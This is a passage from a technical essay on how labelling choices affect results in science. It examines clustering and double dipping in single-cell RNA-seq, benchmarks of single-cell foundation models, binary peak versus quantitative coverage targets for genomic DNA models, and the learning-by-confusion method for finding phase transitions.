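ClusterDE works with any clustering algorithm because it repeats the whole analysis on artificial cells of a single type. It takes the mean and spread of each gene's counts and the correlations between genes from the real data, then draws an equal number of artificial cells from one population with those properties. If the real cells form two separate groups, the artificial cells fill the gap between them.

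The analyst splits the real cells and the artificial cells into two clusters each, then tests every gene in both datasets. Each gene gets a contrast score:

contrast = log₁₀(p-value in the artificial data / p-value in the real data)

A gene that differs only because of the clustering should have similar p-values in both datasets, so its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many large positive scores are false. If 100 genes score 3 or more and four score −3 or less, the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 4)/100, or 5%.

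Song and colleagues first simulated a single cell type and aimed for a false discovery rate of 5%. With only one type, every reported gene is a false discovery, so the rate is the chance of reporting any gene. Seurat's rate was 100% with each of its five statistical tests. ClusterDE's rate stayed below 5% with three of those tests. With the other two, ClusterDE's rates were 28% and 16%, and count splitting's were 68% and 100%.

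They then analysed five real datasets, each from a pure cell line, so all the cells in each should be of one type. ClusterDE reported no genes in 22 of 25 combinations of dataset and test. Seurat, count splitting and another correction called the TN test reported thousands, often more than half of all genes. Song and colleagues attribute count splitting's failures to correlations between genes, which its developers' simulations left out. These correlations could come from gradients within a cell type. ClusterDE copies the correlations into its artificial cells, so it discounts gradients that count splitting would detect. Part of the disagreement is therefore over what counts as a false discovery.

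ClusterDE's definition of one cell type is also a modelling choice. In its model, a single type has one smooth spread of counts per gene and a fixed pattern of correlations between genes. Biologists can inspect the artificial cells and decide whether they would accept them as one type, which is easier than judging an abstract statistical assumption.

Song and colleagues used eight datasets containing two subtypes of monocyte, CD14+ and CD16+. The datasets came from two replicates, each measured with four laboratory protocols. Song and colleagues adjusted Seurat's resolution to give two clusters, which matched the subtypes fairly well in four datasets (adjusted Rand index above 0.5) and poorly in the other four (below 0.2). The same procedure can therefore produce quite different labels from similar blood samples.

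In the four good datasets, ClusterDE usually ranked *FCGR3A*, the gene for the CD16 protein, among its top ten, and usually put *B2M*, a gene active in most cells, below 1,000th place. Seurat ranked both between 10th and 100th. ClusterDE can't repair a bad clustering, though, and Song and colleagues didn't expect it to find useful markers in the other four datasets.

### When extra clusters hide a difference

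Double dipping exaggerates differences between clusters and can also hide differences within them. Researchers often want to know how a disease changes each type of cell. They cluster all the cells, then compare patients' cells with those of healthy people within each cluster. If the disease changes the cells enough, the algorithm may put the patients' cells in separate clusters.

Nicol, Paulson and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Robust identification of perturbed cell types in single-cell RNA-seq data* while testing scDist, their method for measuring such changes. They simulated 4,000 cells of two types, with a true distance of 4 between the two conditions for each type. As they increased the number of k-means clusters, the median distance between conditions within clusters fell towards zero.

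Suppose one gene's expression averages 0 in healthy cells and 4 in diseased cells, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. If the algorithm puts all the cells in one cluster, the difference between the two averages is 4. If it splits the cells at 2, the lower cluster contains nearly all the healthy cells and only the few diseased cells with unusually low expression. Those diseased cells average about 1.6 and the healthy cells slightly below 0, so the difference within the cluster is about 1.7. The rest of the disease's effect looks like a difference between two cell types.

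Nicol and colleagues suggest clustering the cells from only one condition and assigning the remaining cells to the nearest cluster centre. In their simulation, this gave the correct distance even with too many clusters. They also recommend comparing results at several levels of clustering. In a COVID-19 dataset, one cell type labelled PB had 1,977 cells from patients and 86 from healthy people, so they suggest merging it with B cells for this comparison. A biologist studying the immune response might have good reason to keep them separate.

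### Scoring foundation models against annotations

Single-cell foundation models are large networks that researchers train on gene counts from many cells and then adapt to other tasks. Researchers often test whether a model's internal representation groups cells as the existing annotations do.

In *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics*, Chen, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) compared six foundation models without training them further. The table gives the best ARI on each dataset. The last three datasets record where each measurement came from in the tissue.

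| Dataset | What the labels distinguish | Best model | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aorta | Broad cell types | scGPT-spatial | 0.87 |
| Dendritic cells | Closely related immune-cell states | scGPT-spatial | 0.47 |
| Bone marrow | 45 cell populations | scELMo | 0.50 |
| Breast cancer | Tumour and healthy regions | scELMo | 0.35 |
| Mouse embryo | Developing organs | CellPLM | 0.26 |
| Hippocampus | Regions in a brain atlas | CellPLM | 0.13 |

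The models did best where the labels separate very different cells. Which model scores best also depends on the measure. On bone marrow, scELMo had the highest ARI, but CellPLM had the highest normalised mutual information, another measure of agreement. For each model, Chen and colleagues adjusted the resolution until the number of clusters matched the number of annotated classes. This makes the comparison fairer, but an analyst with unlabelled cells couldn't do it.

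Some low scores may reflect the labels more than the models. In the hippocampus, several models produced stripes consistent with the tissue's layers but scored badly because the atlas divides a gradual change into separate regions. Standard analyses of blood cells with Seurat and Scanpy had an ARI of 0.53 with each other, so a model that scores 0.5 against an annotation may agree with it about as well as another standard analysis would. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different data.

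How cells were annotated limits what a high score can show. Chen and colleagues describe their annotations as expert or curated, and *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) uses some test datasets chosen because the original researchers had annotated the cells. Expert annotation is better than using raw cluster numbers as labels, because experts know the markers and can merge or reject clusters. But they often start from clusters of the same gene counts that the model later receives. A high score then shows that the model preserves distinctions the experts could draw from gene expression, but not that those distinctions are natural boundaries between cell types.

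Tests described as "zero-shot" don't avoid this. In *Towards a knowledge-enhanced single-cell foundation model* (2026), the term means that the researchers didn't train the model further, but they still named each new cell by comparing it with labelled ones. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* also includes 99 cell types absent from the model's training data, which is a good check against memorisation, but the names of these types can come from clustering too.

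Souza and Mehta (2026), in *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, ranked the genes within each cell, reduced the data to its main directions of variation, and fitted a linear classifier. This and similar pipelines matched or nearly matched the best results on several of these benchmarks, and often beat the foundation models. One benchmark was Tabula Sapiens 2.0, part of an atlas project whose experts annotated cell types across many human tissues.

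Souza and Mehta conclude that simple linear representations capture much of what makes one cell type different from another. The way cells are labelled could also explain this result. Standard workflows reduce gene expression data to its main directions of variation before clustering, so the resulting labels may be especially easy for a linear method to recover. Repeating the comparison on cells labelled without gene expression would help distinguish between the two explanations.

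Annotation benchmarks still measure a useful ability. To label new samples consistently with an existing atlas, a laboratory needs a model that reproduces the atlas's cell type names, whether or not every boundary between types is natural.

### Evidence from outside the gene counts

Biologists can reply that many cell types don't depend on clustering. They identified B cells and monocytes by their proteins and functions long before anyone could sequence the RNA of single cells. *Statistical significance of cluster membership for unsupervised evaluation of cell identities* recommends this kind of evidence because labels measured separately avoid the circularity.

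Clustering gene expression can recover real cell types when the types are well separated. Neufeld, Perry and Witten mixed monocytes and B cells that a machine had sorted by surface protein, then clustered them by gene counts alone. The clusters matched the sorted types almost perfectly, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.99. The sorting hadn't used the gene counts, so it was an independent check on the clusters.

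Double dipping also did less harm there. The usual method reported 800 of 1,000 genes as different between the clusters, and the corrected methods reported 644 to 714, mostly the same genes. In a separate simulation, ordinary 90% confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters contained the true difference 37% of the time when there were no real groups, 86% when the groups were moderately distinct, and 91% when they were very distinct.

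Independent evidence is less decisive for finer divisions, because it can show that two groups differ without showing that there is a boundary between them. Suppose a protein's level has a correlation of 0.5 with the gene whose normal distribution was split in half. The halves differ in mean protein level by 0.8 standard deviations, with a t of about 4, even though the analyst didn't use the protein to form them. This shows that the gene's variation isn't just measurement noise, but there is still only one population. Finding few cells with intermediate protein levels would be better evidence for two types. Sorting cells by protein doesn't settle the question by itself, because whoever sets up the machine also has to choose a cutoff.

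The location of cells in tissue can support a boundary between clusters or count against it. The liver map also included tissue staining for particular proteins, which can show whether two clusters occupy different places. In the hippocampus, the cells' positions supported the models' gradual stripes over the atlas's sharp regions.

Evidence from patients can show that a group of cells matters, but it may reveal little about which cells belong in the group. Nicol and colleagues found that a subtype of natural killer cells differed between cancer patients who responded to immunotherapy and those who didn't. They turned the difference into a gene signature and tested it on tissue samples from 789 patients in other studies. The signature was associated with survival, while one from plasma cells, which a competing method had ranked first, was not. This is good evidence that the natural killer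 cells are relevant to treatment, but a slightly larger or smaller cluster might have produced a similar signature.

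## DNA models trained on signal cut into peaks

Nearly all cells in a body contain the same DNA, but different cell types use different genes, partly because each type has different stretches of DNA open and different proteins bound to them. Laboratories can measure both along the whole genome, and for about a decade researchers have trained neural networks to predict the results from the DNA sequence alone. Such a network can estimate the effect of a mutation that no one has tested.

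The measured signal varies in strength, but many of these networks learned to predict only whether it was present. Others learned to predict its strength, and comparisons between the two kinds of network show some of the effects of cutting the signal into peaks.

### From sequencing reads to peaks

ChIP-seq is a method for finding where a protein binds to DNA. It uses antibodies to pull out the pieces of DNA attached to the protein, which are then sequenced. ATAC-seq finds open DNA using an enzyme that cuts DNA where it is accessible. Both methods produce many short sequences, called reads. A program matches each read to its place in a reference genome and counts how many reads cover each position. These counts, called coverage, are the source record.

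A peak caller is a program that classifies every position as peak (1) or background (0). Liehrmann, Rigaill and Hocking (2020) write in *Increased peak detection accuracy in over-dispersed ChIP-seq data with supervised segmentation models* that two common peak callers are each typically accurate for only one kind of peak, MACS for sharp peaks and HMCan for broad ones. The analyst must set a threshold for each program. Statistical theory could supply the threshold if anyone knew the exact pattern of noise in the coverage, but the noise varies with the laboratory protocol, sequencing machine and alignment software.

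Even an obvious peak can have several possible edges. If coverage rises in two steps and falls in two steps, the peak could start at either rise and end at either fall, which gives four versions. Liehrmann and colleagues compared three rules: take the narrowest version, take the widest, or put the edges at the largest jumps. The third rule agreed best with regions that biologists had marked by eye. Evidence can therefore settle some of these choices, if we accept the biologists' judgment as the standard.

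### The DeepSEA target

DeepSEA, a network published in 2015, set a pattern that many later projects followed. Its developers divided the genome into bins of 200 bases, the "letters" of DNA, and gave each bin 919 labels. *Deep learning approaches for non-coding genetic variant effect prediction* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists 690 labels for the binding of transcription factors, proteins that help turn genes on or off, 104 for histone marks, which are chemical changes to the proteins that DNA wraps around, and 125 for open DNA. A label is 1 if a peak covers more than 100 of the bin's bases, as *DeepAnnotation* restates the rule. The network's input is 1,000 bases of sequence centred on the bin.

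Peak labels remained in use after DeepSEA. Sei, a 2022 model, predicts about 22,000 of them, and *DeepGeSeq*, a software library for sequence models, includes a retrained DeepSEA as a demonstration.

Building such a target requires choosing a peak caller, a cutoff, an overlap rule and which regions to keep. The overlap rule can change the labels even when the peaks are fixed. If a 150-base peak straddles two bins with 75 bases in each, it covers less than half of each bin, so both are labelled 0. A quarter of the possible start positions for a peak of this length leave it with no bin labelled 1. *Predicting gene regulatory regions with a convolutional neural network* instead uses 1,000-base windows and labels a window 1 if it overlaps a peak region. Its training data also include windows shifted by 500 bases, to reduce artefacts from window edges.

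### What a cutoff does to a mutation

Suppose three regions have signals of 9, 11 and 40, and the cutoff for a peak is 10. Their labels are 0, 1 and 1, so the regions at 9 and 11 get different labels even though their signals are similar, and the regions at 11 and 40 get the same label even though their signals are very different.

Now suppose one mutation halves the strongest signal and another slightly weakens the middle one. The last column gives the probability that a region gets a label of 1, assuming that its measurements vary around its true signal with a standard deviation of 2. A perfectly trained binary model would predict this probability.

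| Signal before and after | Change in signal | Label | Chance of a label of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 → 20 | −50% | 1 → 1 | Above 0.999 both times |
| 11 → 9 | −18% | 1 → 0 | 0.69 → 0.31 |

A researcher who ranked the mutations by the binary model's predictions would put the weaker one first. The stronger effect is almost invisible in the probabilities. A region with a signal of 20 would fall below the cutoff only about once in 3.5 million measurements, too rarely for a network to learn the difference in practice.

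### Choosing a target by its accuracy

In *Deciphering epigenomic code for cell differentiation using deep learning*, Ni and Su (2019) trained networks to predict six histone marks in four types of human T cell. They tried thresholds of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% for how much of a 200-base bin a peak had to cover, and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy. The final networks averaged 91.5% accuracy.

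This procedure finds the target that is easiest to predict, which may not be the one that best describes where the marks are. Changing the threshold changes the labels in both the training and test data. Suppose a mark is present in 300 of 1,000 bins under the 50% rule and in 200 under the 90% rule. A network that always predicts "absent" is 70% accurate under the first rule and 80% accurate under the second, without learning anything about DNA.

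A stricter rule can also remove difficult cases. Ni and Su discarded bins that had none of the six marks. If a bin's only peak covers 60% of it, the bin is a positive example under the 50% rule, but under the 90% rule it apparently counts as unmarked and is discarded. The remaining bins lie mostly well inside peaks, where the sequence may be easier to classify. Data scientists who replace a target because their model predicts it badly also risk removing the difficult cases.

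Ni and Su then examined the sequence patterns their networks had learned, 39% of which matched known binding patterns. They did this only for the most accurate threshold, so the results don't show whether the other four would have produced the same patterns. Comparing targets fairly requires a test that stays the same whichever target the network was trained on, such as laboratory measurements of what mutations do.

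### The same cells with and without the cut

In *Evaluating deep learning for predicting epigenomic profiles*, Toneyan, Tang and Koo (2022) trained many binary and quantitative networks on ATAC-seq data from 15 human cell lines. The binary networks predicted whether a region contained a peak in each cell line, and the quantitative networks predicted the read coverage.

To compare the binary and quantitative networks, they converted each type of prediction into the other. They treated a binary network's log-odds as predicted coverage and measured the correlation with real coverage. They also tested how well the coverage predicted by quantitative networks separated peak regions from the rest. Around peaks, several binary networks separated these regions at least as well as the quantitative networks did, but every quantitative network correlated better with real coverage. Across a whole chromosome,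 where most of the DNA is inactive, the quantitative networks did better on both measures.

Toneyan and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the binary networks did worse because binary labels are fundamentally limiting or because the networks needed more inactive regions in training. The second explanation is plausible because their quantitative networks also did worse across the whole chromosome when trained only on regions around peaks. Training both kinds of network on identical regions would separate the two explanations.

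Sindeeva, Chekanov and colleagues (2023), in *Cell type–specific interpretation of noncoding variants using deep learning–based methods*, built binary and quantitative targets for a model called DeepCT. Their signal was the negative logarithm of a p-value, so stronger evidence of binding or open DNA gave a higher number. For the binary target, they put a 150-base peak wherever the signal exceeded 4.4, choosing both numbers to match the peaks from a standard processing pipeline. They then labelled a 200-base region 1 if a peak covered at least half of it. The quantitative target was the highest signal in the same region.

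They compared the versions by applying the 4.4 cutoff to the predicted signal and checking how well each version found peaks. This is a fair test of how well the two locate peaks, but it ignores the differences in strength that only the quantitative version was trained to predict.

### Predicted effects of mutations

For the mutation test, Toneyan and colleagues used data from CAGI5, a prediction competition. Laboratories had changed individual bases in 15 stretches of regulatory DNA and measured how much each change altered the activity of an attached gene. The quantitative networks consistently predicted these effects better than the binary ones. This is stronger evidence than the correlation with coverage, since neither kind of network was trained on these measurements. The caveat about inactive regions also applies here.

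*Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) also concludes from several later studies that quantitative targets substantially improve predictions for single-base mutations. Koo is the senior author of both papers, so the review is not fully independent, although it also cites work from other groups.

Sindeeva and colleagues scored mutations with the quantitative version of DeepCT and found larger average predicted effects for mutations in children with autism than for those in their unaffected siblings. They didn't report the same comparison for the binary version, so we can't tell from the study whether cutting the signal into peaks would have changed the result.

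### Sequence patterns that attribution finds

Transcription factors recognise short sequence patterns called motifs. Researchers use attribution to find which motifs a network relies on, then test those motifs by inserting them into random DNA and measuring how the prediction changes. Toneyan and colleagues did this for AP-1, a transcription factor whose motif often occurs in the open DNA of one of their cell lines. Two AP-1 motifs together raised the coverage predicted by a quantitative network by more than the sum of their separate effects. They found no strong evidence of this cooperation in binary networks.

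A cutoff could produce that difference. Suppose random DNA has a signal of 4, one AP-1 motif raises it to 12, and two raise it to 30. Each motif alone adds 8, but the two together add 26, more than the sum of 16, so they cooperate. With a cutoff of 10, the labels are 0, 1 and 1, so the second motif seems to add nothing, as in the "A or B" label described earlier. Toneyan and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the cutoff.

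Binary networks still learned most of the other patterns. Both kinds of network learned that the bases next to an AP-1 motif strongly affect its influence, and the lack of cooperation in binary networks was specific to pairs of AP-1 motifs. Toneyan and colleagues conclude that well-trained binary networks can support biological interpretations largely similar to those from quantitative networks, although the interpretations of quantitative networks were more consistent with one another.

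The network's design can also cause differences in motifs. The first layer of these networks contains filters, small pattern detectors that researchers often compare with known motifs. With a standard activation function, the binary networks had fewer and poorer matches than the quantitative ones. Using an exponential activation function in the first layer gave both kinds more and better matches.

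Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, showed that a network's design can greatly change what its filters learn. They planted known motifs in artificial DNA and varied how coarsely the network summarised positions. Two of their networks had nearly the same AUROC, 0.966 and 0.973, but the share of filters that matched a planted motif was 0.7% in one and 98% in the other. The network with few matches had learned fragments of motifs and assembled them in later layers. Comparing filters from a binary and a quantitative network can therefore show the effect of the labels only if both networks have the same design.

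### The case for binary labels

Binary labels ignore variation that may have no biological meaning. If the cutoff is 10 and one run of an experiment gives a signal of 40 and the next gives 44, the label is 1 both times. Labels are more sensitive to variation near the cutoff, where a change from 9 to 11 flips them. Researchers can also keep only the peaks that appear in repeated experiments, as Ni and Su did where they had the data.

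Some noise is worse for quantitative models than random variation because they can learn to predict it from the DNA sequence. The enzyme used in ATAC-seq, for example, cuts some sequences more readily than others. A model that learns these preferences would predict coverage better without getting any better at identifying which DNA is open. Toneyan and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of quantitative models might come partly from learning this kind of noise. The CAGI5 results are evidence that noise is not the whole explanation, because those experiments measured gene activity by a different method.

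For some purposes the binary question is also the right one. A biologist choosing likely binding sites to test may not care whether the signal at each is 20 or 40, and some binary networks were as good as quantitative ones at recognising peaks among active regions. But a developer can still apply a cutoff after training on the signal, as Sindeeva and colleagues did, and can't recover the signal's strength in the same way after training on peaks.

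### What current models predict

The largest recent models predict graded signals. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model that takes a million bases of DNA and predicts thousands of measurements along it, some base by base. These include open DNA, protein binding, histone marks and gene expression. Training on graded signals avoids the choices involved in peak calling, but several other choices remain in constructing the training target.

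A target's resolution is the number of bases that share a single value. Suppose the coverage at four neighbouring positions is 2, 8, 22 and 28, and a model predicts 8, 2, 28 and 22. The correlation is 0.83. If the developer averages the positions in pairs, the measured and predicted values both become 5 and 25, and the correlation rises to 1, although the model has learned nothing more. Toneyan and colleagues found this effect in real data when they averaged the predictions of high-resolution networks over wider bins. A higher correlation at low resolution therefore doesn't show that wider bins are a better target.

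Another choice is how to normalise the raw coverage, or convert it to a common scale. Toneyan and colleagues used the ratio of the signal to a control experiment, while Sindeeva and colleagues used p-values. Suppose a region has 20 reads where chance would give 10. The ratio is 2, and the excess is about 3.2 standard deviations if the counts follow a Poisson distribution. With four times as much sequencing, the region has 80 reads against an expected 40. The ratio is still 2, but the excess is now about 6.3 standard deviations, so a target based on p-values changes with the amount of sequencing. Sindeeva and colleagues also took logarithms and capped the highest values. Above the cap, a mutation that halves the signal may leave the target unchanged, as it may above a peak cutoff.

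The loss determines which errors the model is penalized for. A prediction that is half the true coverage everywhere correlates perfectly with the true coverage but has a large squared error. Of the five losses that Toneyan and colleagues compared, one based on the Poisson distribution worked best for both network designs they tested. One design did best at a resolution of about 1,000 bases per bin, and the other at single-base resolution.

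After training, an analyst must also choose how to reduce a coverage profile to one number, because attribution explains a single number and a profile contains hundreds or thousands. Nagai and colleagues warn that this choice can strongly affect the attributions. For AlphaGenome, the recommended scores for mutations compare the predicted signal within set windows. *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation* gives the window for open DNA as 501 bases centred on the mutation. A mutation that moved signal from one part of that window to another could leave the total unchanged. *ChromBPNet*, which predicts coverage corrected for the enzyme's preferences, computes several complementary measures from each pair of profiles. An analyst can change the measure without retraining the model, unlike a cutoff built into the labels.

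### Standards for explaining genomic models

Explanations of a model can be unreliable even when its target was chosen carefully. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to extract information from 3,575 genomics papers that mention interpretability methods. Of these papers, 86% used only one method, nearly half judged the results by eye, and under 3% tested them in a laboratory. Most reported one to three successful examples and didn't mention failures.

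They then tested five attribution methods on three DNA models trained to recognise the binding sites of five transcription factors. Positive examples were sequences centred on a peak, and negative examples were regions without a peak, matched by chromosome and length. The average rank correlation between two methods' scores for the same prediction never exceeded 0.373. For CTCF, which has a long and distinctive motif, the methods usually found at least half of the known binding site. For SP1 and TBP, they almost always missed it.

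SP1 tends to bind where DNA is rich in G and C, and TBP where it is rich in A and T. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these background proportions confounded the explanations. The labels may have contributed to this. If peak and negative regions differed in their proportions of G and C, a network could lower its loss by learning those proportions instead of the motif. An attribution that missed the motif might then accurately reflect what the network had learned. Using negative examples matched for composition would help test this.

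Zhou and colleagues propose seven guidelines. They say researchers should apply at least three kinds of method and report how well the methods agree, compare the results with random scores and shuffled sequences, and give statistics for all the test sequences instead of selected examples. Researchers should also check that masking the supposedly important bases changes the prediction, and repeat the tests in different kinds of sequence. For laboratory tests, they should choose the cases in advance, sample them from the whole range of scores, and publish the failures. Nagai and colleagues put more weight on new data. They want shared benchmarks based on experiments that alter DNA, ranging from single-base changes to entirely artificial sequences, and want developers to use such experiments to correct their models.

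None of the seven guidelines recommends retraining a model on a target built differently. Several attribution methods could agree with one another and pass the masking test while all describing an effect of the peak cutoff, because they would be explaining the same trained model. Detecting this would require comparing at least two models, either trained on peaks called with different cutoffs, or trained one on peaks and the other on coverage from the same regions.

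## A physics method that moves the label boundary on purpose

*Learning phase transitions by confusion* (van Nieuwenburg, Liu and Huber, 2016) introduced a method for finding phase transitions by varying the cutoff that separates the labels. Physicists try many cutoffs, train a new network for each, and compare the networks' accuracy to decide where the boundary belongs. In contrast, researchers who train a DNA model on peaks usually fix the cutoff first and then study one trained network.

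A phase transition is an abrupt change in a material's overall state as some condition changes gradually. Water boils at 100 °C, for example, and iron loses its magnetism at about 770 °C. Physicists usually locate a transition by tracking a quantity that changes sharply there, such as magnetisation. For an unfamiliar material, they may not know which quantity to track.

Learning by confusion doesn't require that knowledge:

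1. Collect samples of the system across a range of some parameter, such as temperature.
2. Guess a boundary, and label every sample below it 0 and every sample above it 1.
3. Train a network to predict the label from the sample alone, without the temperature.
4. Record the network's accuracy.
5. Repeat with a new network for each guess.

Most guesses are wrong, so samples of the same phase get different labels. This is the confusion in the method's name.

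### Why the accuracy curve looks like a W

Suppose the parameter runs from 0 to 10 with samples spread evenly, the true boundary is at 4, and the network can tell the two phases apart but nothing more. It must then give every sample in a phase the same label, and it does best by choosing the label that is more common in that phase.

With a guess at 2, all samples above 4 have the label 1, and the network gets them right. The lower phase is half 0s and half 1s, so the network gets half of it wrong whichever label it assigns. Those errors are a fifth of all samples, so the accuracy is 80%. With a guess at 4, the labels match the phases and the accuracy is 100%. With a guess at 7, the upper phase is half 0s and half 1s, so the network gets three-tenths of all samples wrong and the accuracy is 70%. Guesses at 0 and 10 give every sample the same label, so the accuracy is trivially 100%.

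Perera, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion-driven machine learning of structural phases of a flexible, magnetic Stockmayer polymer*, give the general formula. For a guess g, a true boundary c and a range from a to b,

accuracy = 1 − min(g − a, |g − c|, b − g) / (b − a)

If there is no transition, the network can only give all samples the more common label, and the term |g − c| drops out.

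| Guess | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True boundary at 4 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| No boundary | 100% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 70% | 100% |

The accuracies in the first row form a W, and those in the second form a V. The rows are identical at guesses 2 and 7, so an analyst who tried only those two couldn't tell whether there was a transition. The evidence for a transition is that accuracy is higher at 4 than at the guesses on either side.

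Arnold and Schäfer (2022) found in *Replacing neural networks by optimal analytical predictors* that subtracting the V from the measured curve shifts the peak towards the centre of the range. An earlier study had subtracted it to try to remove the effect of unequal class sizes. The table shows how the peak can shift. The difference between the rows is 40 points everywhere from 4 to 5, so the true boundary no longer stands out.

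### The original tests

Van Nieuwenburg and colleagues tried the method on three simulated systems. The first was the Kitaev chain, a quantum model of particles on a line with a transition at a known parameter value. The accuracy curve was W-shaped, with its middle peak at that value. A simpler analysis of the data's main directions of variation also separated the two phases, so this first test was mainly a demonstration.

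The second was the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. At low temperatures, most spins point the same way. In an infinite grid, this order disappears at a temperature of about 2.27, in units set by the strength of the interaction between neighbours. The peak was at this temperature for a 20 × 20 grid but not for a 10 × 10 grid, because small systems change more gradually.

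The third system was a chain of quantum spins in a random magnetic field. When the field is strong enough, the chain no longer settles into thermal equilibrium. The simpler analysis found no clear groups, but the accuracy curve peaked at a field strength of about 3, which agrees with earlier work.

As a control, the researchers trained networks on random data with an invented parameter. The middle peak disappeared and left a V, which is evidence that the procedure doesn't produce a W from every input.

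In both quantum systems, the known transition was at the midpoint of the range (−2 between −4 and 0, and about 3 between 1 and 5), so those tests couldn't have revealed a bias towards the centre. Arnold and Schäfer later provided a better check by recovering the Ising transition from temperatures between 0.05 and 10.

### Several transitions in a magnetic polymer

Perera and colleagues applied the method to a simulated chain of 100 magnetic beads, using energy as the parameter. They collected about 500,000 configurations for each strength of attraction between the beads and measured accuracy on the 30% they kept out of training. With weak attraction, the curve had two middle peaks. As the energy falls, the open chain closes into a loop at the first transition, and the loop folds into a compact coil at the second.

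Narrower energy ranges around each peak gave the same peak positions. Conventional measures, such as the distance between the chain's ends, also changed rapidly at those energies.

A third peak appeared with stronger attraction, at an energy where the conventional measures showed only faint changes. It persisted when the researchers repeated the sweep over a shorter range. They speculate that the coil gains extra loops there. This is a good use of the method, because the peak helped them locate a change they hadn't expected.

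### Training settings that affect the curve

The accuracy curve depends on the training as well as the physics. Van Nieuwenburg and colleagues describe the choice of learning rate (the size of each training step) and regularisation (usually a penalty on large weights) as essential. Their learning rates ranged from 0.075 for the Kitaev chain to 0.00000001 for the spins in a random field.

They also stopped training "when a clear W-shape is formed". This rule uses the expected result to decide when to stop, so it could favour finding a peak. They ran one check, on the spins in a random field, by varying the settings and measuring each network's accuracy on samples at the guessed boundary. Accuracy differed least between settings at a field of about 3, where the peak also appeared.

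Arnold and Schäfer avoid the problem by calculating the best possible accuracy without a network. They estimate how often each distinct sample occurs on each side of the guess and assign it to the side where it is more common. Its occurrences on the other side are errors that no classifier could avoid. This method has no training settings, but it needs enough data to estimate those frequencies.

### What the peak measures

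The network behind the W for the Ising model probably learned to estimate energy, though the W might suggest that it learned to recognise magnetic order. *Parameter diagnostics of phases and phase transition learning by neural networks* (Suchsland and Wessel, 2018) compares the network with a much simpler rule, which labels a sample "hot" if its energy is above a cutoff near the average energy at the guessed temperature. The rule's accuracy curve closely followed the network's over the whole range, while a similar rule based on magnetisation did worse above the transition.

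Arnold and Schäfer prove that the best classifier needs only a configuration's energy, because in thermal equilibrium the probability of a configuration at a given temperature depends only on its energy. However, Suchsland and Wessel's network outperformed a rule based on energy alone when they included samples with long-lived walls between regions of opposite spin. Those walls can persist when a simulation is slow to reach equilibrium, which may be why the proof doesn't apply.

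The peak therefore shows where samples change fastest as the parameter changes. Fisher information is a standard measure of this rate. *Machine learning phase transitions* (2023) proves that several machine-learning indicators approximate the square root of the Fisher information from below. *Learning by Confusion Locates a Parametrization-Dependent Fisher Information Maximum* (Issa and Scalettar, 2026) shows that the confusion peak closely follows the maximum of the Fisher information in four models of magnets.

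A rate of change depends on the scale used for the parameter. Issa and Scalettar spaced the Ising temperatures evenly in T, in the logarithm of T, or in 1/T. On a 32 × 32 grid, the choice of spacing changed the peak's distance from the true transition by up to a factor of two. The difference shrinks as the grid grows, but for any finite system, the spacing chosen when constructing the target affects the answer.

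### Peaks without a phase transition

Samples can also change quickly where there is no phase transition. Schlömer and Bohrdt (2023), in *Fluctuation based interpretable analysis scheme for quantum many-body snapshots*, applied the method to the two-dimensional Heisenberg model, a quantum magnet with no transition above absolute zero, and still got a W. Its peak was at a temperature of about 0.8, between the maxima of two ordinary thermal properties at about 0.6 and 0.9, so the network had detected a real but gradual change.

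The peak can also be in the wrong place. In the XY model, where spins can point in any direction within a plane, the transition is at a temperature of about 0.89. Arnold and Schäfer's best possible classifier peaked at about 1.0, where the heat capacity is highest. Suchsland and Wessel's network gave a curve too shallow for them to identify a clear maximum.

*Exploring neural network training strategies to determine phase transitions* (Corte, Acevedo and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats a peak as a sign of a possible transition, to be checked against other methods or known physics. One check is to repeat the analysis on larger systems, where a true transition should become sharper. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) uses learning by confusion alongside four other methods to estimate where the transition lies in experimental data. This estimate then sets the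 labels for training another network, so an error in it would carry over into that network's target.

### When a sample reveals the parameter

The W depends on the network being unable to tell apart samples from the same phase. If the exact temperature can be read from each sample, a good network can reproduce any guessed boundary with 100% accuracy. Arnold and Schäfer point out that the same thing can happen with too little data. If no configuration appears at more than one temperature, a classifier can memorise the temperature each one came from.

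*The Learning by Confusion approach to identification of discontinuous phase transitions* (Richter–Laskowska, Kurpas and Maśka, 2023) reports a partial case in the Falicov–Kimball model, which describes electrons moving among heavy ions. At low temperatures the ions form a checkerboard, and defects appear as the temperature rises. For one version of the model, the AUROC stayed close to 1 over a wide range of guessed transition temperatures at and below the true one. The curve had a plateau instead of a peak, and the plateau was wider in larger systems.

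To find out why, the researchers trained networks to distinguish samples from two temperatures 0.005 apart. Within the plateau, the networks succeeded almost perfectly, although both temperatures were in the same phase. The number of defects rose so steeply there that a sample's defect count nearly identified its temperature.

A weaker network can therefore work better. For the XY model, Arnold and Schäfer got peaks closer to the transition by limiting what the network could learn, for instance by stopping training early. The polymer study may also have benefited from such limits, since Perera and colleagues used small networks and gave each one only the beads' positions or only their magnetic directions. A configuration's energy follows exactly from the two together, so a perfect network given both could have reproduced the labels at every energy cutoff.

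### Sweeping other label boundaries

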